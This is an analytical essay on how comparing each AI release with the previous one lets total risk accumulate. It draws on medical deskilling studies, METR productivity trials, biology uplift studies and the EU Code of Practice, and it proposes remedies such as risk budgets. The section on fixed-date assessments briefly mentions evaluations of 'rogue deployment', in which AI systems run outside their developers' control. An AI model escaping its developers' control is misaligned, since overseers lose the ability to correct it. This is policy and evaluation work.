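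France has extended GAME to driverless road vehicles that carry passengers. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) gives a method for applying it to them. In an English account of the method, *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)*, STRMTG says that its guidance is not binding but that following it is a sign of compliance with the law.

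### What AI developers lack

The first difficulty in applying these rules to AI is measurement. Officials can measure fine particles, and biologists can count salmon. Core damage is too rare to count, but engineers can estimate its frequency from how often pumps, valves and operators fail. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model might contribute to a biological attack, or failure rates for each step. Without them, regulators could set a limit such as 1 in 10,000 but could not reliably tell whether a model met it, and a developer could dispute any estimate that exceeded it.

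Even when a product's performance is easy to measure, a regulator has to require the measurement and keep it in a form that allows comparison. Testers can measure how accurately an AI device detects a disease far more easily than how much a chatbot helps a criminal. Yet the public summaries of most AI devices from 2024 lack the basic figures needed to follow a chain of predicates.

Someone also has to keep the running total. The NRC receives applications from every US nuclear plant, and air quality officials can add up the pollution from all the companies in their area. AI developers work in several countries, release models under different policies and keep much of their evidence secret. Each could track its own total, as Anthropic partly does in its Risk Reports, but none could calculate how much of a shared allowance its competitors had used.

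Finally, regulators and outsiders can enforce these rules. Environmental groups sued the Fisheries Service and forced it to redo its analysis. The NRC's guide is voluntary, but an owner that ignores it still needs the NRC's permission to change the licence. AI developers have some duties under Californian and European law, but they write most of their own thresholds and can revise them. If the Fisheries Service had been free to write and revise its own rules in this way, the reference operation of 2004 would have stood.

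## Studies in which the comparison without AI is disappearing

Even a regulator that can require a comparison with a world without AI needs participants who still work as they did before AI. As AI spreads, such people become harder to find, and those who join a study may no longer perform as they once did. Researchers have met these problems in studies of doctors, programmers and novices in biology. These studies are evidence that comparison groups change, but they did not track any decision to release an AI system, so they don't show that anybody approved a release because of that change.

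### Doctors who had worked with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search a patient's bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The tool ran on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies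 after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI tool arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, on days without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or large. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure attention, but they suspect that doctors who rely on the tool become less attentive when it is off.

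Suppose a company offers a new tool with which doctors detect adenomas in 25% of examinations. That is 2.6 percentage points higher than the doctors' current rate without AI, but 3.4 points lower than their rate before AI arrived. A regulator who compared the tool only with the current rate without AI would conclude that it improves detection.

The real figures were close to this example. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. That was 2.9 points above their unaided rate in the same months and 3.1 points below their rate before they had AI. Either gap could be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that patients at these centres were worse off after AI was introduced, but it shows how the choice of baseline can turn an apparent gain into an apparent loss.

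The fall in unaided detection may also have had causes other than AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests that busier or more tired doctors could explain the lower rate. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have helped test this.

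The patients also differed, in that more of them were men, who have more adenomas, and they were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The fall could also be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good few months by chance will probably do worse in the next few, whatever tools it uses. The centre with the highest original rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the overall fall would have been about 4.5 points instead of 6.

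Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published response, accept that doctors' unaided performance fell but question whether that is necessarily harmful. Doctors with a reliable tool may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They think the danger comes when hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need if the tool fails or misleads them. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

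Budzyń and colleagues also raised a problem with earlier trials. A review of 20 randomised trials had found that AI increased the detection rate by 8.1 points. If getting used to AI had already lowered the comparison groups' detection rate by 6 points, the gain over the doctors' original performance would be only 2.1 points. That is an extreme assumption, and nobody knows how much exposure affected those trials. But they point out that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, which is at least consistent with their suspicion.

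The best evidence against a lasting loss of skill comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before AI, 31.5% with it and 30.0% after its removal. The difference between the first and last periods was not significant.

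The result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the six experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The doctors also had months to improve or decline for other reasons. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, researchers could restore a comparison group by taking AI away for a while, provided people were willing to give it up.

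### Programmers who did not want to give it up

METR found that many programmers were unwilling to work without AI. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR did not allow AI.

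Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four. If she submits all ten, the average saving is 38%. If she holds back the four on which AI helps most, it is 10%. Even if METR randomises the remaining six tasks perfectly, its estimate will be too low for her work as a whole.

The first trial showed early signs of this. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's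 view that the missing tasks would have raised the estimate.

Some of the reluctance may have been due to METR cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50, rather than to better AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR listed several ways to change the design. It could run shorter experiments with higher pay, or give everyone the same task so that nobody could choose which tasks to submit. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that might make people who dislike working without AI even less likely to join. Since then METR has tried other methods as well as randomised trials, and the comparison has changed with the method.

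| Period | What METR compared AI-assisted work with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | The same developers' tasks without AI | 19% more time with AI (interval: 2% to 39% more) |
| From August 2025, original developers | The same developers' tasks without AI | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| From August 2025, new developers | The same developers' tasks without AI | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
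| February–April 2026 | What workers thought they would achieve without AI | 1.4 to 2 times as much value |
| November 2026 | People using an older AI model | 1.8 times as fast |

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and gave several reasons for caution about the results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but METR asked separately about value because people may use AI for quick extra jobs that matter little. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. The median worker estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, even though METR's trial had measured a slowdown at about that time. The trial and the survey involved different people and questions, but the contrast is a reason not to treat workers' memories as a replacement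 for a control group.

In July, METR (2026) used past output as the comparison instead. The average contributor at Anthropic was producing eight times as much code as before, and METR used an economic model to convert this into a gain in overall productivity. In the simplest version of such a model, if coding makes up half of a researcher's work, producing eight times as much code raises overall productivity by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This method doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it assumes that eight times as much code is worth eight times as much, which may be false if AI writes longer code or people use it to write less important programs.

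Epoch AI, a research group, also had no comparison with unaided engineers when it studied AI-assisted software work. Instead, it asked language models to estimate how long an engineer would have needed to produce the same code without AI. It treats this estimate as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

The November pilot returned to random assignment, but its comparison group used an older AI model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

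In this design, nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't withhold tasks because everyone gets the same one. But it measures only how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had already made people twice as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot's result would still be 1.8. METR was testing a method, not deciding on a release. A developer that used the same design for a release decision would be using a moving baseline, perhaps only because it could not recruit anyone to work without AI.

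Trials without AI may also become more expensive. METR expects the extra effort of working without AI to grow as the tools improve, so researchers would have to pay people for increasingly long hours of slow work. OpenAI's threshold for AI research, which uses the researchers of 2024 as its baseline, will become harder to test directly for the same reason.

### When a web search includes AI

Studies of biological uplift test whether AI helps people with little training do biological work that could be misused. The usual control group has the internet but no AI. That was easy to arrange when search engines returned only links, but many searches now return an answer written by AI, so researchers have to decide what kind of internet access the control group should have.

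In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks in 2025, 77 with chatbots and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the second group, on both the devices and the network. This group could read discussion forums but not post questions, and had no email or messaging through which others could pass on answers. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in its main outcome.

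The block mostly worked. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Wider cheating would have made the AI look less dangerous than it was. For example, if AI raised the success rate by 10 points and half the control group secretly used it to the same effect, the trial would measure a difference of only 5 points.

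Blocking AI brings the control group closer to the pre-AI baseline in OpenAI's policy, which is the tools available in 2021. But a firewall that blocks chatbots can't remove every web page written with one. The participants also differ from people in 2021, because all of them, including those who would not get AI, had four hours of training in how to use it before the researchers assigned them to groups.

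A researcher might reasonably prefer a control group with ordinary web search, since that is what a real novice would use today. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with AI blocked, 16% with ordinary search that includes AI answers, and 20% with a new chatbot. Using the search group as the control reduces the chatbot's measured uplift from 10 percentage points to 4. If search engines later adopt the new chatbot, the measured uplift could fall to zero even though novices are no less capable than before.

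Readers therefore need to know exactly which tools a control group could use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with "internet-only" access. A later study could use the same phrase for a control group that sees AI answers at the top of every search, and the two results would not be comparable.

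The tools used by the group with AI can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, so some people worked with better AI at the end of the trial than at the start. This is realistic, but the result reflects a mixture of models rather than any single release.

Asking people without AI how much it would have helped them is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. Between the second and eighth weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

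### What old papers reveal about new ones

Researchers can sometimes measure the total change without asking anyone to give up AI, if they have a good enough record from before it arrived, such as scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) identified 379 words, including "delves" and "potential", that became markedly more common in biomedical abstracts in 2024. It compared each word's frequency with the frequency expected from earlier abstracts, much as statisticians estimate a pandemic's deaths by counting those above the number expected in normal times.

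In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) improved the method and applied it to about 1.2 million open-access papers. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to estimate how often people would have used the word without AI. On this projection, the word "these" would have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%, so AI must have helped with at least 17% of abstracts.

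The true share must be higher, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. If *p* is the expected share of abstracts with the word and *q* is the actual share, then the share written with AI's help is at least

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

For "these", this is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Even this figure assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word, which is untrue. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a large set, and chose the set that gave the highest reliable estimate. In simulations with a known answer, the method came within 2 percentage points of it.

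| Share with signs of AI assistance | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

Earlier studies that used only the simple excess, including the one by Kobak and colleagues, estimated that the share for 2024 was at least 12% to 16%, so the higher figures do not contradict them. A paper counts if an author used AI to edit any part of it, so the higher figures do not mean that AI wrote nine papers in ten. In passages of equal length, signs of AI were about twice as common in discussion sections as in descriptions of methods.

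With 2024 as the baseline, the share of full papers with signs of AI would show a rise of 25 points in 2025. The fixed baseline, projected from 2018 to 2022, also includes the 52% of papers that already had such signs in 2024.

Journals keep every paper with its date, but most AI developers have no comparable record for the risks they worry about. For example, nobody recorded how well thousands of novices performed dangerous laboratory tasks before 2022. The word counts also measure only how widely scientists use AI, not whether their papers have become better or worse.

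Even a good record from before AI becomes harder to use with time. Holzwarth and colleagues warn that a straight-line projection of word use from 2022 becomes less trustworthy the further it extends, because people may pick up words common in AI text in their own writing, or start to avoid them. They think these effects are still small, and their estimates broadly agree with surveys, including one from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used AI to help with writing. But if 40% of abstracts written without AI contained "these" in December 2025, instead of the projected 33%, the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts would be 17%, not 25%.

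## Ways to keep the total change in view

The world before AI gets harder to reconstruct every year, so most remedies for a moving baseline work best if started early. Several only reveal the total change, but a few can also stop a release.

### Two baselines in every report

The easiest remedy is for developers to state two figures for each new model: the risk it adds beyond that of AI already available, and the risk that all AI has added since a stated date. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found them inconsistent about the baseline they use. They recommend that developers specify the baseline, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk from AI by the time it becomes unacceptable.

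*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours comparing people who have AI with people who don't. It warns that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk", as in the example of ten releases that each raise risk by 10%. It especially criticises developers who justify one open model by comparing it with their previous one.

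*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to ask whether AI poses risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. Search engines now give AI-written answers too, so a baseline set at a particular date should also list the tools it includes.

Measuring the total change also requires an estimate of the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a harmful scenario and estimates each part of it as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. Suppose criminals without AI would attempt an attack 20 times a year and succeed 5% of the time, for one success a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 and the success rate to 8%, there are 2.4 successes a year, 1.4 of them added by AI. This method works for crimes that people committed before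 AI, but loss of control has no such baseline, so all of that risk counts as added by AI.

Reporting two figures does not by itself stop a release. In the ten-release example, the tenth report would show a rise of 10% since the last release and 159% since the start, and the developer could still go ahead. A developer could also make the total rise look smaller by choosing a later baseline date. If it set the baseline just after the fifth release, the tenth report would show a total rise of only 61%. It would be better for an outside body to set the date, and developers who change it should publish figures for both dates.

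### A limit on the total

Setting a limit on the second figure would give it some effect on deployment decisions. US regulators already cap the combined pollution added in an area and the total accident risk at each nuclear reactor.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, set out a risk budget mathematically, but for the parts of a single AI system: its data, hardware and models. Each part uses some of the budget, and their combined risk must not exceed the total. The same formula could cover a series of releases, where *r*₁ is the risk added by the first release and *B* is the budget:

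*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *B*

Someone still has to decide how large *B* should be and how to measure harm, and Banerjee and Raju leave both open.

Developers have an interest in a generous budget. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* acknowledges that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public debate and input from many groups. That suggests governments should set the budget, although each controls only its own market. They can't simply adopt an existing standard, because most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose models and cover narrower systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

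Measuring the total is probably harder than agreeing on a limit. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the UK government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. A limit would also need a frequency, say a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI causes such an event. Confirming with 95% confidence that the chance was that low, from experience alone, would take about 3,000 years without such an event.

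A regulator would have to limit something it can measure, such as the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task with the best model available. If 5% could do it with the tools of 2021 and 24% can now, a ceiling of 25% would allow the next model to raise the share by only one percentage point. The test is practical, but it doesn't measure how many people try.

If developers share the limit and draw on it in order of release, each has a reason to launch before its rivals use it up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar danger, in which companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems and each behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Equal shares would remove the rush, but five developers sharing an allowance of 50 points would get 10 each, leaving nothing for a sixth. A regulator could hold some points back for newcomers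 or auction the allowance.

The limit could instead apply to the rate of increase. Suppose the ten releases come three months apart and total risk may rise by no more than 20% in any 12 months. Two releases would raise it by 21%, so the developer could make only one a year. The tenth would come nine years after the first instead of two and a quarter years. Smaller steps wouldn't get around this limit, but total risk would still eventually reach 259. The slower pace would help little unless people used the extra time for research and better defences.

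### Europe's rule on "similarly safe" models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets out in detail when a developer may rely on a comparison between models. Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily sign the Code as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the relevant chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk.

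The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

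If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release and doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards. The developer must still justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

A chain would form if a model accepted in this way could become the reference for the next. The Code does not expressly forbid this. Unless a reference model was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, it must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and the developer must have judged its risks acceptable.

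The better reading is that a model accepted by comparison cannot meet this requirement if its developer used the exemptions. The Code describes parts of the full process as skipped or shortened for such a model, and requires the developer to complete them if the model loses its reference and the developer can't find another. But a developer could argue that it had completed everything the Code required for that model, an ambiguity that one more sentence in the Code would resolve.

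If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, small increases can add up. Suppose it treats a one-point rise on a test as minor. Twenty successive models could each pass without a full assessment, and the last would score 20 points higher than the only model that had one. If the developer instead compared each new model with the fully assessed one, it would have to argue that a 20-point rise was minor, which is much harder.

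Other parts of the rule protect against a moving baseline. A developer can use a rival's model as the reference only if it knows enough about that model. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know enough only about its own models and those for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. This mostly rules out comparisons with a rival's closed model. The exception for models released before July 2025 resembles the US rule that let manufacturers compare new medical devices with untested ones from before 1976. It is less dangerous, though, because the new AI model can't be much more capable than the old one.

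The Code's baseline for security moves. It does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable. The exemption is sensible because thieves have little reason to steal something worse than what they can get for free, but it extends to stronger models each time someone publishes a better open one. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether European law also lets companies use competitors' models as a baseline for safety.

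The table applies these remedies to the ten releases. For the ban on chains, the assumed rule is that a release can pass by comparison if it is no more than 10% above the last fully assessed state. This rule is far looser than the Code's test.

| Remedy | First release affected | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Report the rise since the start | None | All ten go ahead, and the last report shows a rise of 159% |
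| Limit the total to 150 | Fifth | The total would reach 161, so the release stops |
| Limit the rise to 20% in any 12 months | Second | The developer waits until a year after the first release |
| Ban chains of comparison | Second | The total is 21% above the start, so the release needs a full assessment |

A ban on chains is only as effective as the full assessments. Suppose a release passes a full assessment if its total is no more than 150. The second release passes a full assessment at 121 and becomes the new reference, the third passes by comparison, and the fourth passes a full assessment at 146. The fifth, at 161, exceeds the limit but passes by comparison because it is only 10% above the fourth. The sixth, at 177, is the first to fail. A regulator could close this gap by allowing no increase over the reference, or by checking every release against the limit as well.

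### Assessments at fixed dates

An assessment done on a fixed schedule takes place whether or not anyone wants to launch a product. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly work this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk, from February 16 to March 16, of "rogue deployment", in which AI systems run outside their developers' control.

Governments and researchers can also review the whole industry at once. A second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) covered a year of progress in managing AI risk. It noted that three leading developers had recently strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. A report on one company's release would not show that three companies had done this within months of each other.

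The total can grow unnoticed between assessments. If the ten releases came a month apart and assessors looked every six months, they would first see the total at 177, after it had passed 150. Writing up the results adds further delay. METR published its report nine weeks after the period it covered.

An assessment is also easier to ignore when no launch depends on the result. A government could fix this by requiring developers to pause new releases whenever the latest assessment puts total risk above a limit. Williams and colleagues think a slow rise in total risk is more plausible without a regulator or other body to monitor it. An assessor who sees only one company's evidence can't fill that role.

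The EU Code comes close to requiring regular assessments. A developer must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if a model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk. These reports keep the evidence current, but they assess the risk from particular models, not from all AI on the market.

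### The same test for every generation

Running the same test on every generation of AI systems shows the total change without anyone having to estimate what the world was like before. For example, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%.

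In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This was roughly double the score of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and more than sixteen times the score of the best agent in October 2025, 13 months earlier.

The index measures paid work, so its rise is not evidence that risk rose by the same factor. Fable 5.2 also ran at a high effort setting, so some of the gain may come from the model working harder on each project. To keep scores comparable over time, testers have to record such settings and sometimes repeat the test with the old ones.

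Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, was once a standard measure of programming ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If the series had continued, its later scores would not have measured the same thing as its earlier ones.

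When testers replace a test, they can't directly compare scores from before and after the change. Suppose one model scores 60 on the old test, its successor scores 75, and a third scores 40 on a harder replacement. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the third model is better than the second. If the second scores 25 on the new test, the third has clearly improved, though a gain of 15 points on one test needn't equal a gain of 15 on the other. Testers can link the two sets of scores by running both tests on several models before they retire the old one.

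A test can also become too easy. If three models score 96%, 98% and 99%, the gains look tiny even though the failure rate has fallen from 4% to 1%. Keeping the questions secret helps keep them out of training data, but makes the test harder for outsiders to check. Attackers also change their methods, so a fixed test may stop covering the most important threats. A permanent core of questions, with a changing set alongside it, is probably the best compromise.

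### Old models, old records and people without AI

A developer that keeps its old models can repair a broken series by running each new test on all of them. It has to keep the software and settings as well as the weights. It should also keep the safeguards, because a model without them may behave quite differently from the one the public used.

The Code gives developers a small financial reason to delete old models, because they must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The exemption for models less capable than an open one should remove much of this cost once open models catch up. Outside testers would still depend on the developer for access. A public body could hold copies of important models, though it would need good security of its own.

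Keeping written records is a less expensive way to track the total change. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers must keep details of each model's design, tests, results and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and give them to the AI Office on request. That would cover most of a chain of releases, but a developer could discard the record of a 2025 model in 2035, when comparing the newest model with the first would show the most change. Developers should therefore keep the first model's record permanently.

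Researchers can also preserve comparison groups by studying people who still work without AI. A trial in 2026 could serve as the baseline for 2030, though it can't recreate 2021. For example, researchers could film 200 novices attempting laboratory tasks. In 2030, graders could mark these recordings alongside recordings of new attempts without knowing which were which, so a change in the graders' standards would affect both groups equally. The old recordings would be less useful if laboratory equipment changed or if novices in 2030 had learned different things at school.

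### What a fixed baseline costs

A fixed baseline becomes less useful over time. By 2035, hardly anyone will care what a novice could do with a search engine from 2021, and some of the change since then will have nothing to do with AI, such as fraud caused by payments moving online. Developers can estimate and subtract such changes, but the estimate becomes less certain with time. They can also add a newer baseline, as long as they keep publishing the old one.

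A fixed limit can block improvements. Suppose the limit is 150 and total risk has already reached 161. Replacing an old model with one that has better safeguards would lower the total to 155. The new model would still fail a simple check against the limit, so the more dangerous one would stay in use. The limit therefore needs an exception for releases that reduce the total, but developers would have to show that people will stop using the old model.

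Benefits accumulate too, and for a fair comparison they should be counted from the same date as the harms. If each of ten releases of a medical AI system prevents 20 deaths a year and causes 2, together they prevent 200 a year and cause 20, a ratio of 10 to 1.

| What the regulator counts | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms of all ten releases | 200 | 20 |
| Benefits of the tenth, harms of all ten | 20 | 20 |
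| Benefits of all ten, harms of the tenth | 200 | 2 |

Critics of AI would be tempted to use the second row, and developers the third. Even the first row doesn't show who gains and who loses. It also isn't enough to decide whether to make an eleventh release, which might prevent 5 deaths and cause 6, so the regulator still needs the moving baseline for that.

### When the alarm comes too late

A warning at the fifth release is less useful if nobody can withdraw the first four. The Code requires developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, if necessary, when its risk becomes unacceptable, but nobody can recall an open model.

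In the ten-release example, suppose the first and third releases are open and the second and fourth are hosted. If a limit of 150 stops the fifth release, the total stays at 146. Withdrawing both hosted models could lower it to 122 at best. It would fall less if their users switched to the open models, and perhaps not at all if one of the open models was nearly as capable. Open releases can't be withdrawn, so they need a stricter check beforehand.

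The alarm still helps if it stops the next release or gives other people time to protect themselves. For example, software companies can fix more flaws, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. If these defences take six months and releases come three months apart, work has to start at the third release, when the total is 133, for them to be ready by the fifth. Alaga and Chen's advice to prepare before the total becomes unacceptable therefore matters more than the reporting itself.

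The longer governments delay, the more they may risk losing the option to govern AI. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a paper on this risk that proposes steps governments can take now to keep that option open.

Forecasts can provide earlier warning. The Code requires developers to define risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate and may draw on forecasts made with other companies. A regulator with this estimate could ask about the next several releases before approving the first, but would still be relying on the developer's prediction of its own progress.
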